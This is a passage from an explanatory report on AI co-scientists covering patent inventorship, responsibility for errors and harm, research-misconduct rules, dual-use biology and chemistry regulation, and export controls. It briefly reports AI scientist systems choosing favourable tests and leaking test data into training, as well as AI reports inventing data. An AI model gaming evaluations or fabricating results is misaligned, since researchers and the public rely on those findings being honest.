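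In November 2025 the Office replaced that guidance. The new version treats AI systems as "instruments used by human inventors", like laboratory equipment, software and research databases. It has no separate test for AI-assisted inventions. The *Pannu* factors still apply when several people worked on an invention, but not between a person and an AI system, because software can't be a joint inventor. If one person used AI, the only question is whether that person conceived the invention in the traditional sense. Examiners generally presume that the inventors named in an application are correct, and they reject applications that name an AI system.

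The change makes patent applications simpler, but it doesn't settle whether a person can be the inventor of something an AI co-scientist proposed in full. The guidance treats the AI as an instrument, like a microscope, so it can't be named as an inventor. But a microscope doesn't suggest what to invent, and the guidance doesn't explain how a person can form a definite idea of an invention by reading one that software has already written out. The guidance also doesn't bind the courts, which would have to decide the question if a competitor challenged the patent.

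### A compound first suggested by an AI

Suppose a chemist asks an AI co-scientist for a new molecule that blocks a protein in leukaemia cells. US courts have generally required the inventor of a new compound to have in mind both its structure and a workable way to make it. So who invented the molecule depends on what the system returned and what the chemist did next.

The chemist has the strongest case for being named the inventor if the system suggested only a rough family of molecules. Choosing a structure from that family, changing a side group so that the molecule dissolves in blood and working out how to make it would all be part of the conception. A patent on the altered molecule could then name the chemist with little risk.

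The chemist's claim to be the inventor is much weaker if the system gave the exact structure and a working recipe, and the chemist only ordered the compound and tested it. If a human adviser had supplied the same information, the adviser would be the inventor, and the chemist would only have confirmed the adviser's idea, as the government researchers did in the AZT case. Under the 2025 guidance, the system can't be an inventor. The chemist could argue that no human had a definite idea of the invention until a person read and understood the proposal. A challenger could reply that learning about an invention is not the same as making one. The Patent Office may well grant the patent, because it presumes that the named inventor is correct, but the patent might not survive in court.

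Experiments may allow some researchers to claim an invention that an AI proposed. In fields where results are hard to predict, US courts have sometimes held that conception was not complete until an experiment succeeded, because until then nobody had a definite enough idea of the invention. A chemist who struggled to make a compound the AI had proposed, discovered that only one crystalline form was stable and worked out why would have a good claim to have invented that form. Running a routine test that gave the predicted result would support a much weaker claim.

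A new use for an old compound raises a similar problem. Co-Scientist suggested KIRA6, an existing molecule, for acute myeloid leukaemia. Nobody could patent KIRA6 itself as new, but someone might seek a patent on using it to treat the disease. Co-Scientist had written down the drug, the disease and the proposed mechanism before the laboratory tested anything. The experts contributed something by choosing KIRA6 from a list, but choosing a named drug for a named disease may not be enough for conception. If they then found that it worked only in patients whose cells resembled the KG-1a line, and devised a test to identify those patients, they would have a stronger claim to that narrower treatment.

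Who can be named as the inventor can differ between countries. The German court's approach makes it fairly easy to name a person who prompted the software to produce the invention. The European Patent Office requires applicants to name a human inventor but doesn't check whether they have named the right one, so a dispute over who was entitled to the patent is more likely to arise later, in a national court. A laboratory that applies in several countries should therefore choose the inventor according to the rules of the strictest country.

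If the provenance record shows that the chemist rejected the first ten suggestions, changed the eleventh and explained why, it supports the patent. If it shows a one-line request followed by the exact molecule in the claim, a competitor could use it to attack the patent. Deleting the record would be risky, because a US court can penalise a party that destroys evidence it should have kept for a lawsuit. US law allows a patent owner to correct an honest mistake about which people were the inventors, but if no person conceived the compound, the owner has no correct name to give.

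## Who answers for errors and harm

An AI system cannot be an author or an inventor, so people have to answer for a proposal that turns out to be false or dangerous. Answering for it can mean different things. Accountability is the duty to explain a decision and respond to questions about it. Moral responsibility for a harm means deserving blame for it. Legal liability means having to pay compensation or face punishment.

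Suppose an AI co-scientist proposes a chemical synthesis, and a robot running it overnight overheats the mixture and injures a technician. The head of the laboratory approved the run, so she has to explain the accident to the university's safety committee, even though she may have done nothing wrong. An engineer deserves most of the blame, because he had secretly switched off a temperature alarm that kept interrupting the robot. But he may never pay anything, because the university employs them both and its insurer compensates the technician.

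### The responsibility gap

Sometimes it is hard to find anyone who deserves the blame. Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, argued that machines that learn would make such cases common:

1. It is fair to blame people only for what they control. They must know the relevant facts and be able to choose between alternatives.
2. The manual for an ordinary machine describes what the machine will do, which gives the operator control over it. If the machine does something else, the manufacturer is responsible.
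3. A learning machine changes its behaviour during use, so neither the manufacturer nor the operator can predict what it will do.
4. Neither of them has enough control over a particular harmful act to deserve blame for it.
5. Society will not give up such machines, so it has to find another way to deal with the harm they cause.

One of his examples is a lift that adapts to the traffic in an office tower and leaves an executive waiting half an hour on the 34th floor, so he misses a meeting. The manufacturer can reply that the lift had changed its own settings since it was installed.

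The argument applies better to self-driving laboratories than to AI co-scientists that only make proposals. Matthias considered having an expert verify every result, but rejected this for a cancer-diagnosis program because it was meant for places without experts. Co-Scientist is meant for experts, and its hypotheses can do little physical harm until an expert acts on them. In a self-driving laboratory, the software may start the next experiment before anyone has looked at the last one.

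One reply to Matthias is that people can foresee a kind of accident without foreseeing the particular one. A laboratory that knows its software sometimes proposes unsafe mixtures can be blamed for letting a robot make them unattended, even if it didn't know which ones the software would propose. Matthias partly accepts this, since he allows that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling the lifts without a proper warning. He objects that we can't use statistics about a machine's usual performance to determine who is responsible for a particular error. That is true, but we can use them to help judge whether using the machine was reasonable.

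Another reply is that victims can get compensation even if nobody deserves blame. In many countries, employers must legally pay for harm their employees cause at work, even if the employer was careful. Matthias himself mentions taxes and insurance as ways to share the cost of accidents that are nobody's fault. He mostly treats moral responsibility and legal liability together, which makes the gap look wider than it is. A laboratory can also decide before a project starts who will have to explain what happened, whether or not that person is at fault.

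These replies don't cover harms that nobody could reasonably have foreseen, and nobody is to blame for those. Matthias, for example, doesn't blame a NASA technician whose remotely controlled vehicle falls into a hole during a sandstorm on Mars. But a laboratory shouldn't be able to call an accident unforeseeable just because it never looked for the danger.

### The moral crumple zone

The opposite worry is that people will blame whoever was closest to the machine. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) calls this person a moral crumple zone, after the part of a car designed to absorb the force of a crash. The person takes the blame for a system they had only limited control over, and this protects the technology's reputation.

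Elish's first case is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. The operators made it worse by shutting off emergency pumps because they thought there was too much water in the system. The control room had no direct display of the water level they needed, so they had to infer it from another tank, and they misjudged it because that tank stayed full. Managers had also ignored repeated problems with the filters that started the accident, but the early headlines blamed human error.

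In 2009, ice blocked the airspeed sensors of Air France Flight 447, and the autopilot disconnected, leaving control to pilots who had spent most of their careers monitoring automated aircraft. They reacted wrongly, and all 228 people on board died. Airbus already knew that these sensors could ice up and had begun to replace them, but not yet on this plane. Elish points out that regulators certify an autopilot as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified time to take over. If the pilot then fails, the official cause can only be pilot error. An AI co-scientist with a "human in the loop" could create the same problem, since every false claim that reviewers miss can be described as a failure of human review.

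These cases don't show that the operators were blameless. They also can't show how often the wrong person is blamed, because they cover a few famous accidents and how the press, mainly in the United States, described them. Elish also gives a counterexample, the Therac-25, a radiation machine that gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s while its display indicated that no dose had been delivered. The manufacturer was blamed, partly because the accidents became public only after months of investigation.

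The risk of blaming the wrong person is greater for laboratory accidents than for false results. An explosion can make the news within hours, and there may be one obvious person to blame because they were standing next to the robot. A false result usually emerges slowly, which gives investigators time to find the cause. Even then, a doctoral student who ran the software is easier to blame than a professor who set a tight deadline.

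### When it is fair to hold the user responsible

Google's notice for Co-Scientist states that "users are responsible for any decisions they make using the outputs". This rule is reasonable because the scientist, unlike the developer, knows the laboratory, chooses the experiment and can reject the proposal. Developers also could not offer a system that suggests untested hypotheses if they had to pay for every wrong one.

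But the rule is fair only if users can find the errors they have to answer for. Matthias notes that if a candle burns down a house during normal use, the owner is responsible, but if it explodes, the manufacturer is. An invented reference is more like the house fire, because the danger is well known and the user can check whether the paper exists. The missing Ebola sequences are closer to the explosion, because the resulting date looked plausible. A user could have found the problem by comparing the number of records retrieved with the number on the database's website, but only if the output gave that number and the search terms.

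Users need to see the sources and data behind each important claim, any conflicting evidence that an agent discarded, the model version, and the system's error rate on similar work. *The Age of AI Agents Demands A New Scientific Paradigm* (Mo, 2026) cites an evaluation that found faults in two open-source "AI scientist" systems, such as choosing favourable tests and letting test data leak into training. The evaluators needed the systems' logs and code to detect these faults, which readers of the finished papers could easily miss. Asking the AI to explain itself is a poor substitute because, as Mo notes, its explanation may not describe how it reached the answer.

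If an agent makes an early mistake and passes on only the wrong value, as in the drug-safety case that Mukherjee reported, a user who sees only the conclusion can't fairly be blamed for missing the mistake. That user may still have to explain why the laboratory relied on the conclusion and help correct the record.

Developers remain responsible for what they control. They should describe their products accurately, fix known faults and warn past users of any newly discovered error that may have affected earlier results. In the same announcement, Google DeepMind calls Co-Scientist one of the first examples of a "reliable multi-agent system" and makes users responsible for their decisions. Elish found a similar contrast in aviation, where newspapers reported that the Airbus computers would protect passengers from a pilot's mistakes, while US regulations kept the pilot responsible for the flight.

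A notice to users also can't take away the rights of an injured technician or patient who never agreed to it. The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, which covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, treats software as a product and bars manufacturers from using contracts to exclude their liability to injured people. The directive would be easier to apply to faulty software that controls a robot than to a plausible hypothesis that turns out to be wrong.

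The institution has to give scientists the time and training to check outputs, and the freedom to reject them. A university that buys a co-scientist, doubles the number of projects and hires no one to check the results shares the blame for undetected errors. The European Commission's *Living guidelines on the responsible use of generative AI in research* (2026) reflect this division of duties, with separate recommendations for researchers, research organisations and funders.

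### Misconduct, recklessness and honest error

Scientists who publish a false result can also face a charge of research misconduct. The main US rule for biomedical research, the Department of Health and Human Services' *Public Health Service Policies on Research Misconduct* (2024), defines misconduct as fabrication, falsification or plagiarism. Fabrication is making up data or results and recording or reporting them. Falsification includes changing or omitting data so that the record misrepresents the research. Honest errors and differences of opinion don't count as misconduct.

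Institutions must apply the current version to allegations they receive from 1 January 2026. To find misconduct, they must show that it is more likely than not that the person departed significantly from the accepted practices of the research community, and did so in one of three states of mind:

- **Intentionally** means with the aim of carrying out the act.
- **Knowingly** means with awareness of the act.
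- **Recklessly** means "with indifference to a known risk of fabrication, falsification, or plagiarism".

The definition of recklessness matters most for AI. According to Foley & Lardner's *Research Misconduct*, the department first proposed the words "without proper caution despite a known risk". That wording would probably have made it easier to act against a scientist who made a quick, inadequate check, which is careless but may not be indifferent.

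The department's Office of Research Integrity (ORI) issued guidance on generative AI on 14 August 2026. Ankura's *The Research Integrity Challenge Behind ORI’s New AI Guidance* explains that the guidance neither creates a new kind of misconduct nor changes the legal standard. Borghi (2026), in *August 21, 2026*, summarises it as saying that researchers should disclose how they used AI, and that whether a particular use is misconduct depends on what their research community accepts. The National Science Foundation does not accept the use of software as an excuse. Its policy, quoted in Ohio State's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Research Guidelines*, says that misconduct can occur through "tools, including artificial intelligence (AI)-based tools".

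Suppose a biologist asks an AI co-scientist to analyse her experiment, and its report includes results from a control test that nobody ran. She publishes them. The HHS rule would probably apply as follows:

| What she knew and did | Likely finding |
|---|---|
| She asked the system to invent the control results | Intentional fabrication |
| She noticed that nobody had run the control, but published anyway | Knowing fabrication |
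| She knew that the system sometimes invents data, and didn't bother to check | Reckless fabrication |
| She compared the report with the laboratory's records, but missed the invented control | Honest error |
| She didn't know that the system could invent data, and didn't check | Careless, but recklessness is hard to prove |

The last case is a weakness in the rule, because a scientist who never read the warnings has a better defence than one who did. Few scientists could convincingly claim such ignorance in late 2026, and an institution can use training records or the product's own warnings to show what someone knew. But the scientist must have known of a risk of fabrication, falsification or plagiarism, not just of error. Someone who knows that about a fifth of the statements in Kosmos reports were inaccurate doesn't necessarily know that a system invents data. Publishing an AI's misinterpretation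 of real measurements without checking it would usually be bad science but not misconduct.

The rule covers only significant departures from accepted practice, so if most laboratories stop checking AI analyses, a scientist who also stops may seem to be following normal practice. The rule partly guards against this because accepted practices include professional codes and funders' requirements as well as common habits.

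In *AI in research* (2026), the publisher Frontiers argues against treating every AI-related problem as misconduct. This is sensible, because scientists are less likely to report their own mistakes if doing so could end their careers. The HHS rule also leaves institutions free to handle carelessness under their own policies, and to warn others during an inquiry that published data may be unreliable.

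Authors who discover an error should tell the journal promptly, work out which conclusions depend on the error, and correct or retract the paper, whether or not anyone committed misconduct. They should also keep the AI system's logs. Under the HHS rule, knowingly destroying the relevant records after learning of an allegation is itself evidence of misconduct. The rule normally covers only the previous six years, but a scientist who keeps citing or reusing the disputed results for their own benefit can lose the protection of that limit.

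Misconduct cases are brought against individuals, so the AI can't be the accused, and a company that only sells access to it will usually be outside the process. An inquiry may therefore examine the scientist's behaviour in detail but hardly examine the software. Investigators can reduce this imbalance by asking the developer for version histories and known faults before they decide what the scientist should have noticed.

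### Shared projects and self-driving laboratories

Responsibility for harm is harder to assign when several institutions run a project together. Suppose a university's AI agent sends a recipe to a cloud laboratory, a company whose robots run experiments for remote customers. The reaction releases a toxic gas and injures a worker. The university understood the chemistry but had never seen the room. The cloud laboratory knew the limits of its ventilation but not what the reaction would produce. The agent's developer knew that it sometimes confused units. Each can say it lacked the information that would have prevented the accident.

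*Toward Trustworthy Autonomous Science* (Ferreira da Silva, Abolhasani and colleagues, 2026) warns that questions of liability arise as soon as an agent at one institution drives an instrument at another. Its two-year plan schedules shared rules for identifying and governing such agents for the second year, so laboratories can't yet rely on a common system. The HHS rule helps only with misconduct, and only after something has gone wrong. If institutions hold a joint inquiry, they must choose one to lead it, and that one should collect the others' records.

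Partners should agree in writing before the first experiment who reviews the hazards, who can stop the equipment, who keeps the logs, who leads an investigation and who pays for insurance. The institution that houses the robots should usually answer for physical safety, because its staff can see the equipment and switch it off. The team that set the research goal should answer for the scientific claims. Ferreira da Silva and colleagues describe commercial systems that give an agent a signed permission for a single action. If each permission records who granted it, investigators can trace a command to a person as well as to software.

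In a self-driving laboratory, no one can approve each experiment if the next one starts within seconds. A person can still answer for the robot's limits, such as the permitted chemicals, the maximum temperature and the conditions for stopping. If the robot causes harm while staying within those limits, the person who approved them has to explain why they seemed safe. If it exceeds them, attention shifts to whoever built or maintained the controls. The limits then help divide responsibility, much as Matthias expected a manual to do. To know whether the robot exceeded the limits, the laboratory needs measurements that the AI agent can't alter, such as those from a separate temperature sensor.

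### One named person for each AI contribution

Mo proposes that research papers should list what AI contributed, in categories such as suggesting hypotheses, designing experiments, analysing data and writing code, and should name the person responsible for verifying each contribution. This goes further than the usual rule that the authors are responsible for everything, which can let each assume that another has checked. It also lets a laboratory match the work to people's skills, so that a statistician answers for the analysis and a chemist for the synthesis.

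The most obvious problem is the number of contributions to review. Reading the 949 sessions in Anthropic's enzyme search for 20 minutes each would take about 316 hours, or nearly eight working weeks. A person who signed for all of them without reading them would be a moral crumple zone, taking the blame for errors they had little chance of catching. Mo suggests automated checks for routine material, human review of random samples and flagged items, and full review of the most important claims. In the enzyme search, a named biologist could reasonably have answered for the 20 detailed reports and checked a sample of the other sessions for promising candidates that the agents had missed.

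Dividing the work can also leave errors that fall outside everyone's part. A chemist might correctly check a compound's structure and a statistician the analysis, without either noticing that the data came from a different compound. Someone still has to answer for how the parts fit together, and it should usually be the senior scientist who decided to rely on the result.

Naming a person is fair only if that person agreed to the task beforehand, understands the subject, can see the underlying evidence and has the power to reject the contribution. The paper should state what the person checked. A reader learns much more from "Compared all 12 doses with the instrument's files" than from "verified by J. Smith". Junior researchers need particular protection, because they often do the checking but can't easily refuse a supervisor who wants to publish.

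Mo acknowledges that the wider proposal would require spending on infrastructure, create more paperwork and raise privacy concerns when logs contain sensitive data. The paper argues for naming people but doesn't test whether it reduces errors. A journal could test this by asking for named verifiers on a random half of its AI-assisted submissions, then having independent experts look for errors in both halves. Until someone runs such a trial, it makes sense to name people for the claims that a paper's conclusions depend on and for any decision that could injure someone, and to leave minor uses such as correcting grammar to the authors' general responsibility.

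## Which AI proposals count as dual-use research

Some correct proposals are dangerous because someone could use the results to cause harm. Research is called dual-use when it has a legitimate purpose but its results could also be used this way. A study of how a virus enters cells, for example, could help someone design a vaccine or make the virus more infectious. Because the term covers a large part of biology and chemistry, governments regulate a much smaller group of projects.

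US officials long called this group "dual-use research of concern". Their 2012 definition covered life-sciences research likely to produce knowledge, products or technologies that someone could directly misapply to threaten public health, agriculture, the environment or national security. But a project needed special review only if it used one of 15 listed agents and toxins and was likely to have one of seven listed effects.

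Most rules on dangerous research apply only when there is a specific trigger, such as a listed agent, a kind of experiment, a quantity or an export. An untested AI proposal usually involves none of these because it is only text. Most of the rules therefore don't apply until someone acts on the proposal, with export law the main exception.

### US policy since May 2025

The US government had planned to introduce broader rules on 6 May 2025, and universities had prepared for them. An executive order stopped this the day before, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*. The order, the White House's *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research* (2025), targeted "dangerous gain-of-function research", which gives a biological agent new or stronger properties that make it more dangerous.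 It called for an end to federal funding of such research and gave officials 120 days to revise or replace the planned rules, but they took more than 14 months.

The replacement, *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (20 July 2026), bans federal funding for work on biological agents if the work aims for, produces or carries a substantial risk of producing any of seven outcomes, and could also have serious consequences for society. The outcomes include making an agent more harmful, helping it spread, changing which hosts it can infect and recreating an extinct agent.

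*New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research* (Cobb, 2026) describes the policy as a move from a limited list of pathogens to an approach based on possible consequences. This suits AI co-scientists in one respect, because they could propose organisms that nobody has made yet, which a list can't include. But scientists can check a list quickly, whereas judging consequences takes expertise, and experts may disagree.

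Scientists who apply for federal money must state in writing whether their project meets or might meet the definition. If it might, they must weigh the risks and benefits with a review body at their institution that has at least five life-science experts. If an agency then wants to fund the project, a single national panel reviews a fuller assessment, if possible within 90 days, to make sure the work does not fall under the ban. Scientists whose project unexpectedly produces a banned outcome must stop at once and report it within 24 hours. Scientists who break the rules can lose up to five years of federal life-sciences funding, as can their institution.

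The system depends heavily on scientists' own judgement. The panel may audit up to a quarter of the "no concern" statements each year. Even at that limit, the audit would miss about three in four mistaken statements, although the funding agencies also check the statements.

The policy isn't yet fully in operation. Funding agencies had until 17 November to issue guidance, and institutions have until mid-January 2027 to set up their review bodies. Harvard Medical School's *Immediate*, a list of regulatory changes with entries up to 16 November, still advised institutions to watch for guidance from the National Institutes of Health (NIH). Projects that NIH had already flagged remained paused. 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), published on a Chinese business-news site, counts 40 paused projects, about half of them related to tuberculosis.

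### From the screen to a grant application

The policy does not prohibit purely computational research "unless it involves an entity of concern", meaning a country, institution or person that US officials consider a security risk. This exemption explicitly includes using software to design new forms of biological agents. But the policy applies if a funding application includes plans to make or modify a dangerous agent, even when the idea came from a computer.

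Suppose a university biologist asks an AI co-scientist how an animal virus adapts to its host, and one of its proposals is an experiment that would let the virus infect a new species. She can read and delete the proposal without declaring anything. She must declare the experiment if she includes it in a federal grant application, and the government may refuse to fund it. If a charity pays instead, the funding ban doesn't apply, but a university that receives federal life-sciences money must still identify such work and report it to its main federal funder each year.

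Official oversight therefore begins when someone plans an experiment, leaving the laboratory and the software's developer to oversee the research goal and the proposal. One practical reason is that a co-scientist can return dozens of ideas in one run, most of which nobody will test, and a national panel could not spend weeks reviewing each one.

The exemption does not draw a clear boundary. Institutions that receive federal life-sciences money must evaluate all their life-sciences research, which under the policy includes bioinformatics, against the policy's definitions. The consequences they must consider can include an "information hazard", which is harm from the spread of knowledge itself. A cautious university might therefore send a computational project for review even though the policy doesn't ban it. The exemption may also change. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences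 policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) reports that the White House plans a group of officials from several agencies to monitor developments where AI and biology meet.

### Institutional biosafety committees

An institutional biosafety committee reviews the safety of biological experiments at a university, hospital or company. It assesses the organisms, equipment and staff training, and decides what precautions the work needs. NIH's current guidelines require a committee to have at least five members, including at least two who have no other connection with the institution.

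Biosafety committees mainly ask whether the laboratory can do an experiment without infecting its staff or letting anything escape. Dual-use reviewers consider what other people could do with the results. An experiment can easily pass one review and fail the other. For example, a fragment of a virus may be safe to handle, but the data from it could show someone how to make the whole virus more dangerous. The July policy encourages institutions to put biosafety committee members on the new review bodies, which should help connect the two reviews.

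NIH (2026) describes the current requirements and a proposed replacement. The current rules apply to institutions that receive NIH support and work with recombinant or synthetic nucleic acids, which are DNA or RNA that people have joined together or made. The draft would extend them to other laboratory research with biohazards, including unmodified microbes that cause human disease. In its *Request for Comment* (2026), NIH also promises to reduce the administrative burden on low-risk research. Public comments closed on 19 October, and NIH has not yet adopted the draft.

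Both versions concern physical work, so a committee wouldn't normally see an AI proposal until a scientist wanted to test it. It would then review the experiment as if a person had suggested it. That is reasonable for containment, because the organism is equally dangerous whoever had the idea. However, a committee that usually reviews conventional experiments may need outside advice if software has designed something with no close natural relative.

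Since June 2025, NIH has published the membership of the committees registered with it, and it expects institutions to post the committees' meeting minutes publicly.

### Chemical weapons law

In chemistry, the most important international agreement is the Chemical Weapons Convention, which came into force in 1997 and has 193 member states. Its three lists, called schedules, group chemicals by how dangerous they are and how widely industry uses them. The convention tightly limits Schedule 1 chemicals, which have few or no peaceful uses. Industry makes Schedule 3 chemicals in large amounts, and a plant has to declare one only if it makes more than 30 tonnes of it in a year.

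Because the schedules alone could not cover a new poison, the convention also has a general-purpose criterion. Under this criterion, any toxic chemical counts as a chemical weapon unless someone intends it for a permitted purpose and the type and quantity fit that purpose. Permitted purposes include medicine, farming, research and protection against chemical weapons. The criterion covers chemicals not yet invented, including those an AI might propose.

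Suppose a co-scientist suggests a molecule to kill tumour cells, and the molecule, like many cancer drugs, would also be very poisonous to people. A laboratory that makes a few milligrams to test on cells has a permitted purpose. Someone who makes the same molecule to poison people has made a chemical weapon, even if the molecule is not on any schedule. A laboratory that made several kilograms with no trial planned would have to explain why it made so much.

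An untested proposal isn't a toxic chemical, so it normally falls outside the Chemical Weapons Convention. But the convention also bans developing chemical weapons, and member states must make banned activities a crime for everyone on their territory. A person who used an AI system to design a chemical weapon could therefore break the law before making anything, although a prosecutor would need good evidence of intent.

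Routine inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention cover only physical sites, and inspectors can measure quantities of chemicals much more easily than they can judge what the chemicals are for. In 2022 the US company Collaborations Pharmaceuticals reported that its drug-discovery software had listed 40,000 potentially toxic molecules in under six hours, as an exercise for a conference on weapons control. The company had nothing to declare because it made none of the molecules and its purpose was protective. Nobody knows how many would have been as toxic as the software predicted, but the exercise showed that a company could produce such a list without coming under any of the convention's routine checks.

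### Export controls on materials

Materials research has no equivalent of a biosafety committee for dual-use risks. Its main dual-use rules are export controls, under which a company or university needs a licence to send certain goods, software or technical information abroad. The 42 countries in the Wassenaar Arrangement agree on a common list of items with military uses, and each enforces it under its own law. Entries for materials often set a threshold for a measurable property, such as a fibre's strength or the temperature an alloy can withstand.

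Export controls can apply to information on a screen. Export law defines "technology" as specific information needed to develop, produce or use a controlled item, and emailing it to another country is an export. In the United States, showing it to a foreign colleague in the same building can count as an export to that colleague's country. In 2008, a US jury convicted J. Reece Roth, a professor at the University of Tennessee, partly for giving foreign graduate students access to technical data from an Air Force drone project. He received a four-year prison sentence.

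Whether a proposal is controlled depends on how detailed it is. A prediction that an unknown crystal might be very strong would probably not be controlled, because nobody has shown how to make the crystal or that it reaches the control threshold. Detailed instructions for making a known, controlled alloy could be controlled even if a language model wrote them. It is less clear who the exporter is when software running in the United States sends such instructions to a scientist in another country. A laboratory that shares a co-scientist with foreign partners should ask its export-control office before it starts a project on controlled materials.

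US export rules exempt published information and most fundamental research that scientists are free to publish. University laboratories are therefore exempt from many of the controls, while companies that keep their results secret are not. Oversight of US biology has the opposite effect, because its strictest reviews are a condition of public funding.

| Rules | Main triggers | An untested proposal | Private laboratories |
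|---|---|---|---|
| US policy of July 2026 | A dangerous outcome, in work at institutions with federal life-sciences funding | Not banned as computational work; covered once a funding application includes plans for the experiment | Encouraged to follow it if they receive no such funding |
| NIH biosafety rules | Work with engineered or synthetic DNA or RNA | Not covered | Covered only if NIH supports the institution |
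| Chemical Weapons Convention | A harmful purpose; listed chemicals and quantities | Usually not covered, unless someone is developing a weapon | Covered through national law |
| Export controls | Sending controlled goods, software or information abroad | Covered if it contains controlled information | Covered |

### Anthropic's laboratory and other private work

US lawmakers have never extended the main biosafety and gain-of-function rules to everyone. Under the July policy, institutions without federal funding are only "strongly encouraged" to adopt similar oversight, though refusing may hurt their chances of later federal funding. The policy states that stopping all dangerous gain-of-function research would require new legislation, and it leaves privately funded work to a group of officials. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* points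 out the same gap for synthetic DNA orders, where the new federal rules cover only grantees.

Anthropic's biology laboratory in the San Francisco Bay Area, announced in September 2026 along with the company's disputed enzyme discovery, is a current example. Anthropic says one team does everything from training Claude in biology to running the experiments, so the company that develops the AI also chooses what to ask it and tests the answers.

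According to Anthropic's announcement, quoted in Bot Mutiny, the laboratory works only at biosafety levels 1 and 2, the lower two of four levels of precautions, and human scientists do all the laboratory work. The announcement also says the laboratory does "not handle pathogens that can infect humans". This is stricter than level 2 requires, because many microbes that cause treatable human diseases are usually handled at that level. Bot Mutiny found no mention of a biosafety committee or outside audit.

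Anthropic may have a committee that it didn't mention, and nothing suggests that the laboratory has broken a rule or harmed anyone. The work the company describes, on viruses that infect bacteria, is fairly low-risk. But if Anthropic receives no NIH support or federal life-sciences funding, these rules don't require it to set up a committee, publish minutes or report dangerous results to a funder. The public would then have to rely on the company's own description. Anthropic could largely fix this by voluntarily registering a committee with NIH and publishing its minutes.

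Private laboratories still have to obey some laws. Any US laboratory that holds the most dangerous listed pathogens and toxins must register under the Federal Select Agent Program, whoever funds the work. Cambridge, Massachusetts, has required private laboratories to follow NIH's rules on engineered DNA since 1977. In Britain, anyone who works with genetically modified microbes must assess the risks and notify the Health and Safety Executive before first using a site. Cambridge and Britain both have large biotechnology industries, which suggests that governments can regulate private laboratories without stopping biotechnology.

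### Disagreement about the risk

Official assessments treat AI-assisted biological weapons as a serious possibility. According to Forkast, US intelligence agencies warn in their 2026 threat assessment that biotechnology could lead to new biological threats from states with offensive weapons programmes. The government's AI Action Plan of July 2025, quoted by Nextgov, warned that AI could open new routes for malicious people to make harmful pathogens. In June 2026 the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic signed an open letter describing a "real possibility" that the knowledge barriers to biological weapons would erode. Both know what their models can do, but the stricter rules on DNA orders they called for would fall mainly on other companies.

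In March 2025, the US National Academies concluded that existing AI tools could not design a new virus and that making one would still require difficult laboratory work. The first part of that conclusion was out of date by September 2025, when scientists at Stanford University and the Arc Institute reported working AI-designed genomes for viruses that infect bacteria. These viruses don't infect people, and the scientists still needed skill and equipment to make them.

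Experts also disagree about how much AI helps at the laboratory bench. A randomised trial published in February 2026 gave 153 novices laboratory tasks relevant to working with viruses. About 5% of those with AI models completed the core tasks, compared with about 7% of those who had only the internet, a difference well within what chance could produce. Because so few people in either group succeeded, the trial could easily have missed a modest benefit. The participants also used models from mid-2025. Forkast reports that Anthropic, in its own assessments, found that its later model Fable 5 could significantly help a malicious user.

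Novices may also be the wrong group to study. In *Anthropic report*, Gounder (2026) discusses five cases in which scientists used Claude for research that could have supported the development of biological weapons. A trained scientist already has many of the practical skills that the novices lacked, so even a little advice might be useful. But research that could support a weapon is dual-use research, and that description alone doesn't establish that anyone in the five cases intended harm. Gounder's main objection is that Anthropic blocked the chats voluntarily and that no law would have required it to.

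### Rules for ideas and data

Supporters of regulating information argue that rules on experiments come too late. People who want to cause harm won't apply for a grant or consult a biosafety committee, but they can read a published paper or use a model trained on its data. Nobody can reliably withdraw information once it has spread, so these supporters prefer to restrict a small amount of especially dangerous information before it becomes public.

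In February 2026, Bloomfield and colleagues proposed in *Science* that governments and scientists create biosecurity levels for data, modelled on the biosafety levels for laboratories. Most biological data would stay open. At higher levels, for data that could do more to help an AI model learn dangerous abilities, users would face stricter checks and have to use more secure computing systems. An AI co-scientist could search the restricted data only on behalf of an approved user.

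Some evidence suggests that withholding training data limits what a model can do. The developers of Evo 2, an AI model trained on DNA, excluded viruses that infect humans, other animals and plants from its training data, and the model performed poorly on those viruses. But much of the excluded data is still public, and anyone can download Evo 2 and train it further. Restrictions would therefore be more effective for data that laboratories have not yet produced than for data that is already public.

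The objection from scientific freedom has a well-known precedent. In 2011 a US advisory board asked two journals to withhold details of experiments on how bird flu spreads between mammals, but reversed its advice a few months later. The Dutch government told Ron Fouchier, one of the scientists, that he needed an export licence to send his manuscript abroad, and he applied under protest. Scientists need to know whether they can publish a project before they start it, and these scientists found out only after they had their results.

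Vague rules can also discourage harmless work. The July policy covers "potential" gain-of-function research if relevant experts would expect a dangerous outcome with "a non-trivial likelihood". One university might take that to mean a 1% chance and another 20%. According to 虎嗅网, the epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, who has long supported tighter controls, fears that the policy could be too loose or too strict in practice. The biosecurity expert Gigi Gronvall believes it is meant to frighten people away from infectious-disease research in general. Rules for ideas would probably be even harder to apply, because reviewers would have no organism or experimental plan to examine.

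Restrictions could also delay medicines. CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* reports the American Society for Microbiology's warning that the policy will make it harder to respond to outbreaks. The society's chief strategy officer, Allen Segal, would prefer spending on safer facilities and training. The policy does allow work on essential medical products and offers faster reviews in emergencies, with a target of 30 days or less. But developers began designing COVID-19 vaccines within days of the virus's genome becoming public in January 2020, so even a 30-day wait for data could be harmful.

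These objections are strongest against broad rules on what scientists may ask or publish. They are weaker against controls on a few clearly defined kinds of new data, as long as scientists know the categories in advance, can appeal a refusal and can get access within hours during an outbreak. If a co-scientist returns a proposal that looks dangerous, laboratories can already keep it off shared drives and out of drafts until someone qualified has reviewed it.

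## Screening research goals, results and orders

Snakebites kill roughly 100,000 people a year, and most antivenoms still come from the blood of horses or sheep injected with venom. As an alternative, a biochemist at a US university might ask an AI co-scientist to design a small protein that neutralises one of the toxins in venom. Her purpose is legitimate, but the project involves a toxin, a designed molecule and synthetic DNA, and any of these could lead somebody to stop it before she runs an experiment.

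Screening means checking a user, research goal, output or order for possible misuse before it goes further. AI developers screen users, goals and outputs, and suppliers screen orders. The biochemist would meet the checkpoints in this order:

| Checkpoint | Who decides | What they compare | After a flag | Appeal |
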